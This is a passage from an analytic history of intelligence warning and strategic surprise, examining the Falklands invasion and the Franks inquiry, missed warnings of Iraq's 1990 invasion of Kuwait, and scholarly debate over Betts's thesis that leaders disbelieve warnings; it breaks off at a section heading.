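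Doubt about a source's loyalty also matters more for reassuring reports than for alarming ones. In an invented example, a prime minister sees a 20 percent chance of attack in October, and her best agent reports that the enemy will wait until the end of the year. If an honest agent would send that report one time in five when an attack was coming and nine times in ten when it wasn't, the report lowers her estimate to about 5 percent. If there is also a one in four chance that the enemy controls him, and a controlled agent would send that report nine times in ten either way, her estimate falls only to about 9 percent. A controlled agent can send false alarms too, but leaders can check an alarm against what the enemy's army is doing. When Marwan gave his warning on 5 October, two armies were already in position to attack, so Meir could act on it without deciding whose side he was on.

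It also helps to separate a source's documents from his opinions. Marwan supplied authentic papers on many subjects, but by the former analyst's account he gave his estimates of when Egypt would attack only by word of mouth. Those estimates deserved less trust than the papers, whose quality was no evidence that the estimates were right.

One famous source can draw attention away from others. In an essay on a missed "golden" report, Amos Gilboa, a former head of research in Military Intelligence, describes the Yahmur report, a separate item of the highest value that arrived on the afternoon of 5 October, 22 hours before the war and well before Marwan met Zamir. He writes that many people in Israeli intelligence have never heard of it.

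## Did Britain have warning of the Argentine invasion of the Falklands in 1982?

On 2 April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that it claimed as the Malvinas. The British inquiry that followed found that the government had no warning of the decision to invade and could not have had any. Unlike the Agranat Commission in Israel, it blamed nobody. If that finding is right, the case counts against Betts's thesis about leaders who disbelieve warnings.

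### The Franks inquiry

Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher set up the inquiry in July 1982 under Lord Franks, a former ambassador to Washington. Its other members were two Conservative and two Labour politicians and Sir Patrick Nairne, a retired civil servant, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *The Falkland Islands* (1983). Their task was to review how the government had met its responsibilities for the islands before the invasion. They read the intelligence reports and cabinet papers, and questioned ministers, officials, embassy staff and islanders.

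The Franks Report came out in January 1983, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation has published its text online. Officials amended some of the report's references to intelligence before its release. In a letter from 10 Downing Street (1983), Thatcher assured Michael Foot, the leader of the opposition, that Franks had agreed to the changes and that none of the references had been removed.

The Franks committee asked whether the government could have foreseen the invasion and whether it could have prevented it. It answered no to the first question. On the second, it declined to attach any "criticism or blame" to the government for the decision of the junta, the military chiefs who ruled Argentina (closing paragraph, quoted in Hansard, 1983). The report's earlier chapters are much more critical of the government.

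### An attack by steps

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which issues Britain's intelligence assessments, made its last full study of the threat in July 1981. It expected Argentina to escalate by steps, probably starting with diplomatic and economic pressure, such as cutting off the air link, fuel and medical services it provided to the islands. The committee saw a distinct possibility that Argentina would occupy an uninhabited island nearby, as it had done at Southern Thule in 1976, and some risk that it would land a small force in the Falklands, far from the capital, Port Stanley.

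The last paragraph of the assessment was more alarming, saying that if Argentina gave up hope of a peaceful transfer of sovereignty, there was a high risk that it would turn to force, perhaps swiftly and without warning. In that case, the JIC could not rule out a full-scale invasion. The Franks Report found that the assessment had considerable influence on ministers and officials, though they seem to have taken more notice of the steps than of the last paragraph.

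By then British ministers knew that hope was fading. The only settlement they thought might work was leaseback, in which Britain would hand over sovereignty and rent the islands back. When the junior minister Nicholas Ridley raised the idea in the House of Commons in December 1980, MPs from all parties attacked it, and the islanders also opposed it. Ridley proposed a campaign to persuade the public, but in September 1981 Lord Carrington, the Foreign Secretary, rejected this and decided to ask Argentina for proposals instead. The ambassador in Buenos Aires protested that Britain now had no strategy beyond "a general Micawberism", after the Dickens character who always expects something to turn up.

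The military alternatives were expensive. The table lists the main precautions open to Britain and the obstacles officials saw to them, mostly as of September 1981.

| Precaution | Cost or obstacle |
|---|---|
| Leaseback | Hostility of Parliament and the islanders |
| Runway long enough for aircraft from South Africa | About £16 million; bad weather, or an Argentine refusal to let aircraft divert to its airfields, could still stop flights |
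| Chartered ship to replace Argentine services | About £8,000 a day |
| Fleet to deter a full invasion | A carrier, four destroyers or frigates, supply ships and up to a brigade of troops; might provoke the attack |
| Keeping HMS Endurance | Other claims on the defence budget |

HMS Endurance, an ice-patrol ship, was the only regular naval presence in the area. In June 1981 the government announced that it would withdraw her the following spring to save money. Carrington asked John Nott, the Defence Secretary, to keep her and wrote to him twice more in early 1982, but Nott refused. The islanders' councils protested, and more than 150 MPs signed a motion against the withdrawal. Argentine newspapers reported that Britain was "abandoning the protection of the Falkland Islands", and an intelligence report in September 1981 quoted an Argentine diplomatic view that the withdrawal was a deliberate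 political gesture. Franks concluded that the government should not have announced the withdrawal and should have reversed it later in 1981.

### The signs of early 1982

General Leopoldo Galtieri became president of Argentina in December 1981. On 27 January 1982 his government demanded monthly talks, limited to one year, that would end in British recognition of Argentine sovereignty over the Falklands. A well-connected columnist in the Buenos Aires newspaper *La Prensa* had just written that, if talks failed, Argentina would take the islands by force that year. British and Argentine officials met in New York at the end of February and agreed on a bland joint statement. On 1 March the Argentine foreign ministry published its own version, which claimed the right to "choose freely the procedure which best accords with her interests".

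Thatcher did react. On a telegram about the Argentine press she wrote, "we must make contingency plans", but officials did not answer because they expected ministers to discuss the subject soon in the cabinet's Defence Committee. On 8 March she asked Nott how fast ships could get to the Falklands, and learned four days later that a frigate would need about 20 days.

The Defence Committee was due to meet on 16 March. Carrington put off his paper until Argentina had replied to a message he meant to send, but he never sent the message. The JIC's staff had started a new assessment but were holding it for the same meeting, so they never finished it. In November, December and January they had considered updating the July assessment, and decided each time that nothing important had changed. The Defence Committee did not discuss the Falklands between January 1981 and 1 April 1982.

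Most of the secret intelligence in these weeks was reassuring. Several reports said that Argentine officials and officers doubted there would be an invasion, and one said the talk of invasion was psychological pressure. On 10 March a defence intelligence officer wrote that only the Argentine navy favored force, and only if there was no progress by the end of June. Franks suspected that the JIC's staff gave more weight to this material than to the newspapers. He also noted that Argentina had made threats for years without serious consequences. Israel's Military Intelligence had drawn much the same lesson from false alarms.

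### The ships of 1977

On 5 March an official, John Ure, told Carrington that the previous government had once secretly sent ships to the area. Carrington asked whether the Argentines had known. Ure said no, and Carrington dropped the subject.

In the autumn of 1977, when Labour's James Callaghan was prime minister, the Argentine navy was arresting foreign fishing boats near the Falklands, and fired on one of them. The JIC judged that if coming talks broke down there would be a high risk of forceful measures, but that an invasion was unlikely, though it "could not be discounted". On 21 November ministers decided to send a nuclear-powered submarine to the islands and two frigates to wait about a thousand miles off. They knew that these ships could not stop a determined attack, but wanted them on hand to meet a smaller one, and agreed on rules for when they could open fire. The talks in December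 went reasonably well, so the ships came home. Ministers considered sending them again for the next round in February 1978 but decided against it.

The report does not say how much this cost, but it mainly meant committing three warships for some weeks. It is doubtful that the deployment achieved anything. Franks found no evidence that Argentina ever learned about the ships, and Argentina could not have been deterred without knowing about them. Carrington's question was therefore fair if the purpose was deterrence. But the ships also gave ministers an option they would otherwise have lacked if the talks had failed.

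The warnings of 1977 and 1981 were almost the same, down to the phrase about not discounting an invasion, so their wording does not explain why ministers acted on only one of them. In 1977 the Foreign Office asked for a paper on military options at the end of October, the JIC produced a fresh assessment within days, and ministers met about three weeks later to choose a response. In March 1982 the assessment was eight months old and no meeting took place. Franks calculated that 5 March was about the last day on which a deterrent force could have sailed and arrived in time. The officials who mentioned the precedent to Carrington did not recommend following it. (Whether a small chance of disaster justifies a cheap precaution is a question for a later section.)

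### South Georgia and the junta's decision

On 19 March an Argentine naval transport landed a party of scrap-metal workers on South Georgia, a British island some 800 miles east of the Falklands. Their employer, Constantino Davidoff, had a contract to dismantle its old whaling stations but no permission to land. The workers raised the Argentine flag. London ordered Endurance to South Georgia with marines to remove them, then told the ship to wait while diplomats sought a solution. On 24 March the British defence attaché in Buenos Aires warned that removing the men could escalate into an occupation of the Falklands. The next day London learned that Argentina was sending warships to prevent their removal.

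On 29 March Thatcher and Carrington decided to send a submarine, which could not arrive until 13 April. Intelligence that day indicated that Argentina was preparing an amphibious force and meant to scout a beach in the Falklands. On 30 March Carrington and a defence minister advised Thatcher against assembling a large fleet, because it would be highly provocative unless Argentina was preparing to invade, "of which there was no sign". There were signs by then, but they were hard to interpret. Argentina held naval exercises every year, other reports mentioned only seizing an outlying island, and Britain had no satellite pictures or regular coverage of Argentine military movements to show what was normal.

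On the morning of 31 March, JIC analysts judged that Argentina did not want to use force first. That evening Nott saw intelligence that the Argentines planned to act early on 2 April. Thatcher asked President Reagan to telephone Galtieri, who at first refused the call, and the navy began to prepare the force that later recaptured the islands. Britain had good tactical warning, but only about a day and a half of it, and the islands were three weeks away by sea.

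Franks dated the junta's order to invade to 31 March at the earliest. The Argentine foreign minister reportedly said later that the final decision came on the evening of 1 April. Violent protests in Buenos Aires over the government's economic policies on the night of 30 March probably contributed to the decision. If the junta did decide this late, the British were in the same position as the Americans watching Mao in October 1950, because their adversary had not yet made up his mind. Ships needed two or three weeks to arrive, so Britain would have had to act before the junta had made a decision that British spies could discover.

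### Nicoll's study

Just before the invasion the JIC had been reading about its own mistakes. It had asked Douglas Nicoll, a senior intelligence official, to examine how well it had warned of past acts of aggression. He found several habits of mind behind its errors:

- Mirror-imaging is assuming that whatever would restrain the British government, such as public opinion or the risk of condemnation abroad, will restrain a foreign one.
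- Transferred judgement is assuming that the other side sees the facts, such as the military balance, as British analysts see them.
- Perseveration is sticking to an early judgement and fitting later evidence to it.

Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee* gives an example of the first two from 1968, when the JIC considered Soviet intervention in Czechoslovakia "unlikely" a few weeks before it happened.

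The minutes listed by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation show the committee discussing Nicoll's work week after week in March 1982. One set describes the committee as "alert to the lessons to be learnt from Nicoll". On 18 March, the day before the landing on South Georgia, the committee discussed a request for a less secret summary from Sir Frank Cooper, the top official at the Ministry of Defence, who had found the study fascinating. On 25 March it discussed which allies could have a copy. According to the Foundation's *Falklands/JIC*, the next meeting's agenda included both the Falklands and Nicoll, and the members learned that Thatcher thought the study excellent.

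The July 1981 assessment and its reception fit Nicoll's list well. British officials would have tried sanctions before force, and they expected the junta to do the same. They kept the July judgement through three reviews and began a new assessment only in March. But biases are easy to find once the outcome is known, and the JIC's staff had a reason for each decision not to revise the assessment. *Margaret Thatcher and the Joint Intelligence Committee* (2012) records that Thatcher had a critical discussion with the JIC's chairman, Sir Patrick Wright, on 25 April. Nicoll's study remained secret for some 25 years, and *Between Franks and Butler*, an article on British intelligence in the Gulf War, finds that his lessons on warning had apparently not been learned by 1990.

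### The case against Franks

Critics attacked the Franks Report as soon as it appeared. In the Commons debate Labour proposed an amendment, printed in Hansard, that condemned the government for not discussing the islands in Cabinet or the Defence Committee for fifteen months, and for failing to respond to a risk "which it knew to exist". Another speaker, in a transcript from the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, objected that the report's closing paragraph dealt only with whether Galtieri would invade on 2 April rather than at some other time. Callaghan called the report a whitewash. According to *Lawrence Freedman*, a review of Freedman's official history of the campaign, Freedman does not call it a whitewash but rejects the verdict that nobody could have foreseen the invasion.

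The objection about the date is a good one. Franks asked all his witnesses whether they had thought an invasion likely at the beginning of April, and all of them said no. This shows that the government was surprised, but it is weak evidence that the government could not have known better, particularly as many of the witnesses had reputations to protect. Britain also put few resources into intelligence on the region. According to *Between Franks and Butler*, the Secret Intelligence Service had one officer in all of South America, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had one analyst for the South Atlantic. In October 1981 the JIC asked for more intelligence on Argentina's intentions, but nobody provided more resources. Franks accepted that extra resources might not have revealed plans known to so few people.

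His finding about tactical warning survives these objections. Britain had no reliable notice of an invasion in time to stop it, and probably could not have had any. But it did have strategic warning. The JIC had told ministers that the danger would rise sharply if Argentina lost hope in negotiation, Carrington had told his colleagues in September 1981 that Britain had little to offer, and from January 1982 Argentina was working to a deadline. Ministers did not disbelieve any of this, so the case only partly fits Betts. They expected trouble later in the year, after a period of sanctions, and put off paying to prepare for it. As late as 29 March the Treasury refused to use its contingency reserve to replace the islands' air and sea services if Argentina cut them off. Keeping Endurance or sending a submarine in early March would have been fairly cheap, though no one can say whether either would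 have changed the junta's mind. Leaseback might have removed the cause of the dispute, but ministers would have had to defy Parliament and the islanders.

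## Why did American warnings that Iraq would invade Kuwait in 1990 not change policy?

On 2 August 1990 about 100,000 Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait, a small oil state on Iraq's southern border, and deposed its ruling family. American intelligence had watched the troops gather for two weeks and had counted their tanks, so it knew far more than the British had known about Argentina in 1982. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers accepted the count, but they and many of the analysts doubted that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, meant to use the troops.

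Warning officers distinguish between what an adversary's forces could do, its capability, and what its leader has decided to do, its intention. Satellites and military attachés can measure much of the capability, but the intention may be known to very few people or may not be settled yet. A government that wants to frighten a neighbor into paying has to assemble a force that could invade, so for some time a bluff looks the same as preparation for an attack.

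Saddam had reasons to want money. Iraq came out of its eight-year war with Iran in 1988 with debts of about $80 billion, according to *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023). Kuwait was one of the lenders, and it was also keeping oil prices low by pumping more than its quota from OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. In January 1990 Iraq asked the emir of Kuwait to cancel $8 billion of debt and give it another $10 billion, but he refused.

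### Two weeks of troop movements

*A Chronology of Defense Intelligence in the Gulf War* (Shellum, 1997), compiled for the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), is the fullest dated record of what American analysts saw and is available online from the Federation of American Scientists. In November 1989 the DIA issued two papers on Iraq. In one, it described Iraq's military options against Kuwait without estimating how likely Iraq was to use them. In the other, which looked ahead to 1992, it judged that Iraq was unlikely to attack any Arab neighbor except possibly Syria, because Iraq wanted to protect its image of moderation.

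Military planners took Iraq's military capability more seriously. The DIA had already sent them a scenario in which Iraq invaded Kuwait. Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters responsible for American forces in the Gulf, based an exercise called Internal Look on that scenario. CENTCOM ran the exercise from 20 to 28 July 1990, while the real invasion force was assembling.

The crisis became public on 17 July, when Saddam accused Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates of conspiring against Iraq by overproducing oil. The first unconfirmed reports of a troop build-up in southern Iraq arrived the same day. By the 19th the DIA had reports of two divisions moving toward the border, and by the 22nd it had counted 305 modern T-72 tanks and 198 artillery pieces north of Kuwait. British military attachés drove down from Baghdad and identified the insignia of 17 brigades. According to *Between Franks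 and Butler*, analysts in London used these to confirm that all eight divisions of the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops, were moving.

CENTCOM and the DIA raised their "watch condition" three times in twelve days. The scale runs from four, a potential threat, to one, a clear and immediate threat. CENTCOM had put Iraq on level four in April. Both went to level three on 21 July, level two on the 24th and 25th, and level one on 1 August, the first time any command or agency had gone to level one before a conflict began. But a watch condition only indicates how concerned intelligence officers are and how much attention they should give a problem, so raising it brought more analysts and satellite coverage but did not move any troops.

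In the DIA's main assessment of the crisis, on 25 July, analysts wrote that Iraq could overwhelm Kuwait's forces, seize limited objectives within 48 hours and take the whole country in five days. They also wrote that Iraq was "unlikely to use military pressure" and was using its troops to force Kuwait to accept its demands over oil and money. A reader deciding whether to act would have looked to the judgment about Iraq's intentions.

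### The regional officer and the daily digest

The DIA's senior officer for the Middle East, Pat Lang, repeatedly wrote to his director that Iraq meant to attack, while the agency's published reports were much calmer. The table uses the chronology to compare his messages with those reports.

| Date | Regional officer | Published DIA reports |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | The activity is "not a rehearsal" | Iraq is unlikely to use significant force; small incursions are possible |
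| 27 July | Tells Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq is going to invade | Tensions are subsiding; Kuwait will probably give Saddam most of what he wants |
| 30 July | Iraq is not bluffing | Some military action is likely if Kuwait holds firm |
| 31 July | The force could take Kuwait and Saudi Arabia's oil-rich Eastern Province | Iraq may consider taking what Kuwait will not give |

By 30 July the two columns differed more about Kuwait than about Iraq. Analysts writing the published reports thought an attack depended on Kuwait refusing to pay, and they expected it to pay. Other agencies attached the same condition. The CIA thought an attack "highly likely" within days if Kuwait did not give in, and Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, a little less alarmed, said that it could not rule out military action in the "medium term". According to the chronology, the negotiations failed on 31 July, yet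 tensions "seem to be at a lower level". By the reasoning of the previous day's digest, the failure should have increased concern about an attack.

In his message of 30 July, Lang wrote that Saddam had moved "a force disproportionate to the task at hand, if it is to bluff". *The Commanders*, an online account that appears to follow Bob Woodward's 1991 book of that name, quotes the message. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took the message as Lang's personal opinion because it contained no new hard information. Powell also noticed that the Iraqis had too little ammunition and communications equipment in place, and no aircraft positioned to support a ground attack.

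Powell's test was reasonable, because an army needs the things he was looking for if it intends to invade, but may not bother with them if it is bluffing. However, the test could be conclusive only when the attacker was nearly ready. On 27 July the DIA had reports that the Republican Guard's supply units were moving south. On 1 August analysts confirmed that artillery had moved to forward positions, and Lang drafted a highest-priority warning of an attack that night or the next morning. This was good tactical warning, but it left less than a day to respond.

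### Charles Allen's warnings

The other dissenter was Charles Allen, the national intelligence officer for warning on the National Intelligence Council, which advised the Director of Central Intelligence. His job was to alert senior officials to dangers that the regular analysts might be missing. On 25 July he issued a "warning of war" memorandum. He wrote that Iraq had nearly enough troops in place to occupy much of Kuwait and put the chance of some military operation at better than 60 percent, according to an article by Richard Russell quoted in SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen*. Russell found this bolder than the judgments in the CIA's daily publication for senior officials. On 1 August Allen issued a "warning of attack".

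In an interview for *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel 1997), an Air War College study, Allen said that he had been unable to convince top American leaders that Iraq was doing more than bluffing to make Kuwait pay. Like Lang, he reasoned from the size of the build-up. He thought it was much larger than Iraq needed to seize the Kuwaiti end of the cross-border Rumaila oilfield, and he said that Saddam's speeches had not been a defining part of his analysis.

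Allen's 60 percent covered everything from a raid on that oilfield to the conquest of Kuwait. Someone could have accepted the figure and still expected a border incident that did not call for American forces. (Whether odds like these should have been enough to act on is a question for a later section, as is how a warning officer wins a hearing.)

Officials also had some reason not to defer to Allen's judgment. In October 1973 he reviewed intelligence on the Egyptian and Syrian exercises, concluded they were a bluff and said so in the President's daily briefing, according to a magazine profile quoted by SourceWatch. "In retrospect, I don't know why we didn't give more warning," he told a conference covered by New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). That mistake may have made him warier, but nobody in July 1990 could have known that his judgment would be better this time.

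### Why policymakers expected it to pass

On the day Allen wrote his first warning, Saddam summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie. She had little notice and no instructions, and had expected to see her usual contacts at the foreign ministry. During the two-hour meeting she told Saddam that the United States took "no position" on his dispute with Kuwait. After the invasion Iraq published its own transcript, and critics in Congress and the press accused her of giving him a green light to invade.

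The historian Chardell, using Iraqi, American and British records, finds that Glaspie was repeating a standard line of neutrality over the border. She had told an Iraqi official much the same at least twice in the previous week, and a State Department official had told Iraq's ambassador in Washington. On 24 July Washington sent the line to its embassies across the Gulf, Western Europe and Japan, adding that it would be "disturbing" if Iraq set oil policy by force of arms. This largely clears Glaspie but not her government, which had several times stated a neutrality that may have sounded like permission.

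Glaspie's statement that the United States took "no position" probably did not sound like permission to Saddam. Iraqi intelligence had spied on her meeting with Kuwait's ambassador on 21 July, and Saddam ordered a front-page newspaper article presenting the meeting as proof that Kuwait and the United States were working together. If he believed this, he had little reason to take her statement at face value.

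The meeting did more to reassure the Americans. Halfway through, President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt telephoned Saddam to say that Kuwait had agreed to talks in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Glaspie titled her cable "Saddam's Message of Friendship to President Bush" and left two days later on a planned holiday. She reported his warning that Iraq would have to respond if publicly humiliated, but described him as pleading as much as threatening. Richard Haass, who handled the Middle East on the White House staff, read her reports and told the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, that Iraq was engaged in "a form of gunboat diplomacy that should pass peacefully".

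Friendly Arab leaders told Bush much the same. King Hussein of Jordan said by telephone at the end of July that he hoped "something will be worked out". Mitzel quotes James Baker, then Secretary of State, who wrote in his memoirs that the king and Mubarak were still describing Saddam's threats as bluster on 31 July, and that most allies had privately worried that Washington would overreact. These assurances reflected a widespread belief that Arab states did not attack each other.

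Kuwait's own behavior seemed to be the best evidence of how serious the threat was. Kuwait put its forces on full alert on 17 July and deployed them to the border on the 23rd, but partly stood them down on the 26th because it was growing more confident about the OPEC talks. Washington had little reason to be more worried than Kuwait was.

These reassurances came through different people but largely originated with Saddam. He told Glaspie directly that he would negotiate. Mubarak relayed a promise from Saddam, including to the Kuwaitis. By the Iraqi account, Saddam had promised only not to use force before the Jeddah talks, but Mubarak told Kuwait that Saddam would not use force whatever their outcome. Charles Powell, Margaret Thatcher's private secretary, later said of the British, "we knew where every tank was, but we got his intentions wrong", because they had believed what Saddam told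 other Arab leaders. Lang and Allen relied on evidence that would have been much harder for Saddam to fake.

Analysts and officials also relied on older assumptions. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dumb Intelligence*, CIA analysts thought the war with Iran had damaged Iraq's army too badly for it to invade, although that army had ended the war with five crushing offensives in 1988. The British assumed that Saddam expected Western retaliation and would not want his people to suffer it, an example of the mirror-imaging Nicoll had described eight years earlier. Iraq had also threatened Kuwait before without invading. A CIA study of the 1960s describes Iraqi leaders who constantly talked of expansion but were preoccupied with rivalries at home.

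Thatcher later thought that her government had to some extent "allowed the wish to become father to the thought". The New York Review of Books notes that on the day of the invasion Baker was in Siberia, Powell was about to go on vacation and the ambassador to Saudi Arabia was already on leave.

CENTCOM and the DIA had a formal system of warning indicators for Iraq and raised it to its highest level, but American policy did not change before the invasion. An official British review found that London had no such system and suggested that having one might have made the assessments more credible to ministers. The American experience casts doubt on that suggestion.

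### What Saddam feared

Whether a stronger American response could have stopped the invasion depends on why Saddam ordered it. The usual explanation is that he wanted Kuwait's oil and expected to get away with taking it. If so, a clear threat might have changed his mind. Chardell argues that he acted mainly out of fear. From late 1989 Saddam believed that Soviet decline would leave the United States unchecked for about five years, until Japan and Germany restored a balance, and that America and Israel would use those years to weaken Iraq. He saw a critical American radio editorial, a human rights report and a freeze on farm credits as parts of one campaign, although the freeze came from a dispute between departments in Washington. He came to believe Kuwait was overproducing oil as part of the same plot, to ruin Iraq's economy before an Israeli air strike.

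On 27 June Saddam told his closest advisers that the Kuwaitis did not understand words and "we have to use another language with them". His government drew up two plans. Plan A was to seize two Kuwaiti islands and a strip of territory no more than 50 kilometers deep, and Plan B was to take the whole country. Plan A was more likely until late July, when Saddam decided that holding all of Kuwait would give him more leverage to deter the United States and Israel. His delegation returned from Jeddah late on 1 August, and he and a few others made the final decision just before midnight.

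This timing partly excuses the analysts who expected limited action, because Saddam himself was leaning toward it until the last week of July. It also undermines Mitzel's claim that Saddam's public speeches made the invasion a near-certainty by 17 July. In the same speeches, Saddam had threatened in April to use chemical weapons against Israel if it attacked Iraq, and in May most observers expected a war between those two countries. Allen's estimate of a better-than-even chance of some kind of operation was about as good a forecast as the facts of 25 July allowed.

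Chardell's evidence for the midnight decision comes mostly from Iraqi memoirs, and that decision cannot fully explain the invasion. The invasion began within hours, so the army must already have been prepared for Plan B, and the meeting may only have confirmed an order the generals expected. Much of the testimony about fear also dates from after the invasion, when Iraqi leaders had a motive to say they had no choice. Chardell acknowledges this but answers that they had said similar things, in public and in private, for months before.

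### What Washington could have done

The United States made one military gesture, sending KC-135 tanker aircraft to the UAE on 24 July for an exercise called Ivory Justice, which the chronology describes as a demonstration of American concern and support. The exercise cost little and put few Americans at risk. The Iraqis asked the American embassy about it, but the tankers could not stop an army, and they were sent on behalf of the UAE, not Kuwait. In the embassy's cable about the Iraqi query, Glaspie repeated that Washington took no side in the dispute with Kuwait, which must have weakened any signal the tankers sent.

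Bush could easily have told Saddam that the United States would fight for Kuwait, but his administration had not decided that it would, and seems to have done so only in the three days after the invasion. Without that decision, Bush would have been making a threat he might not carry out. He would also have offended the Arab governments that wanted to settle the quarrel themselves. Saddam took Kuwait's appeal to the United Nations that July as another offense because it brought in outsiders.

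The evidence is mixed on whether a warning to Saddam would have worked. He told Glaspie that if the Americans pushed Iraq far enough, it would not care how many missiles they fired back, but he could have been either desperate or bluffing. If Chardell is right, a threat would have confirmed Saddam's belief in a plot. It might even have strengthened his case for Plan B, since he wanted all of Kuwait partly as a defense against American power. But his fear of the United States could also have made a threat effective, because deterrence relies on fear. Chardell shows that Saddam expected American hostility, but not that he expected a large American army to drive him out.

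Moving ships would have been slower and more visible. The aircraft carrier *Independence* was close enough to strike Iraqi forces by 6 August, four days after the invasion, so an order in the last week of July might well have brought it within range in time. The ship was already at sea, so the main drawback would have been diplomatic. In February Saddam had cited the American fleet in the Gulf as a reason to distrust Washington. A carrier would have made the risk of war with America harder for Saddam to ignore, though it could not have stopped Iraq's eight divisions.

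Ground troops would have been the strongest signal, but also the hardest to arrange. Mitzel points to 1961, when Britain sent forces to Kuwait in response to an Iraqi threat and no invasion followed, though this does not prove that the troops prevented one. In 1990 CENTCOM's commander did not brief Powell and the Secretary of Defense on deployment options until 31 July. The Americans also needed a host country, but Kuwait was standing down its own army, and Saudi Arabia agreed to take American forces only on 6 August, when Iraqi troops were near its border.

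A few years later, Iraqi troops moved toward Kuwait again, and this time Washington sent a single brigade of Marines. *The CIA's Weakest Link* calls the deployment a bluff that worked, since the Republican Guard could have overwhelmed the brigade. But Saddam had lost a war to the United States by then, so the episode is limited evidence of what he would have done in 1990 if Washington had sent troops.

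Washington could also have used its warnings to influence Kuwait instead of Iraq. On 25 July the DIA asked permission to share intelligence on Iraq with Kuwait and its neighbors, and two days later Lang and his colleagues told Kuwait's ambassador plainly that an invasion was coming. Bush could have told the emir the same and urged him to keep his army on alert or offer more at Jeddah. Pressing for a larger offer would have helped Saddam extort money from a friendly state, and it would not have ended his suspicions of the United States and Israel. But in most official assessments that week, an attack depended on what Kuwait did, and the Iraqi delegation reportedly went home from Jeddah complaining that the Kuwaitis had refused to change their position.

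## Were most strategic surprises really warned of?

Betts argues that surprise attacks succeed mainly because leaders disbelieve warnings. This explanation fits a case only if someone gave a usable warning and the leaders rejected it. The table shows whether each of the five wars meets both conditions.

| Attack | Official estimate | Who saw the danger better | What leaders believed | Step that mainly failed |
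|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany on the Soviet Union, 1941 | Germany would deal with Britain first; reports of a spring war were disinformation | Soviet foreign intelligence and its agents | The same as the estimate, which was fitted to their view | Interpretation, distorted by fear of Stalin, and then belief |
| China in Korea, 1950 | Full-scale intervention "not probable in 1950" | Edmund Clubb; the X Corps intelligence staff | The same | Interpretation |
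| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | Low probability of war | A few junior officers; at times the head of the Mossad | The same, with some doubts | Interpretation |
| Argentina on the Falklands, 1982 | Pressure by steps, with a risk of sudden force if talks lost all hope | A Buenos Aires columnist | Trouble later in the year | Decision, because ministers put off precautions |
| Iraq on Kuwait, 1990 | A bluff, and from 30 July probably some military action if Kuwait refused to pay | Pat Lang and Charles Allen | A bluff | Interpretation of Iraq's intentions, and then belief |

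The official estimate was as wrong as the leaders were in 1950, in 1973 and for most of July 1990. Thatcher's ministers did not disbelieve their official assessment. Stalin fits Betts's account best, though an official assessment supported even his view.

The third column shows that somebody was right every time, but this supports Betts less than it seems to, because somebody is usually sounding an alarm in quiet years too. Suppose ten offices watch a hostile neighbor, and each has a one in five chance of raising an alarm in a year when no attack is coming. If they judge independently, at least one will raise an alarm in about 89 out of 100 such years. Real offices read each other's reports, so the true figure would be lower, but finding a lone dissenter in the files after an attack is still weak evidence that the government had a warning it could have recognized.

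### Levite and Midway

The Israeli scholar Ariel Levite made the main challenge to Betts's second premise, that victims usually had substantial evidence of the coming attack. In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* (1987), he argued that true warning was often absent, and compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later.

By May 1942 Joseph Rochefort's codebreakers in Hawaii could read part of Japan's main naval code, as The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes. They knew that a large force would attack a place the Japanese called AF. To check their guess that AF was Midway Island, they had the base there radio in plain language that its water plant had broken down. They then read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet intelligence officer who had lost track of the Japanese carriers in December,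 could now forecast their arrival. According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), nine days passed between his forecast and the sighting of the carriers. That was just enough time for Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, to repair the carrier *Yorktown* and put three carriers in position. American planes sank four Japanese carriers.

On Levite's reading, the navy lacked warning before Pearl Harbor, since it used good information as soon as it got some afterward. Shmuel Bar takes the opposite view in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown* (2025). He thinks that surprises nobody could have imagined should be rare, and calls Pearl Harbor a misreading of signals. Both can be right, since Americans could easily imagine a Japanese attack but had no specific information about the attack on Pearl Harbor.

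Betts replied to Levite in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989), and Levite answered in the same issue of the journal. Midway is an awkward comparison with Pearl Harbor for explaining how wars begin. In May 1942 nobody had to be convinced that Japan would attack Americans, and Nimitz could move his fleet without provoking a war because the country was already in one. He also had the recent attack on Pearl Harbor in mind. Both the quality of the information and leaders' readiness to use it improved between December 1941 and June 1942, so comparing the two battles cannot show which mattered more.

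The warning was also disputed. Safford (2020) recounts in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* that codebreakers in Washington disagreed with Rochefort's team, and that Nimitz had to choose between them. The argument for preparing was that the navy might look silly if the Japanese did not come, but if they came and it was not ready, it would be "a case of Pearl Harbor all over again".

### Hindsight

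In January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, passed on a rumor from a Peruvian diplomat that Japan would open a war with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. Naval intelligence did not believe it. The rumor is now a famous unheeded warning, but Japan had not decided on the attack when Grew reported it. Historians remember the rumor because it came true. They also remember that the British ambassador in Moscow correctly guessed Germany would invade the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, while the wrong dates are mostly forgotten.

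One remedy is to find out what well-informed outsiders thought before the event. Ikani cites a poll of 905 scholars of international relations, taken just before Russia's intervention in Crimea in 2014, in which only 14 percent thought an annexation likely. European governments that doubted the warnings therefore held a view that was common among experts. The poll doesn't excuse those governments, because they had reports of troop movements that the scholars had not seen, but it gives a better idea of how clear the danger looked than a list of the warnings that proved right.

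### The missing cases

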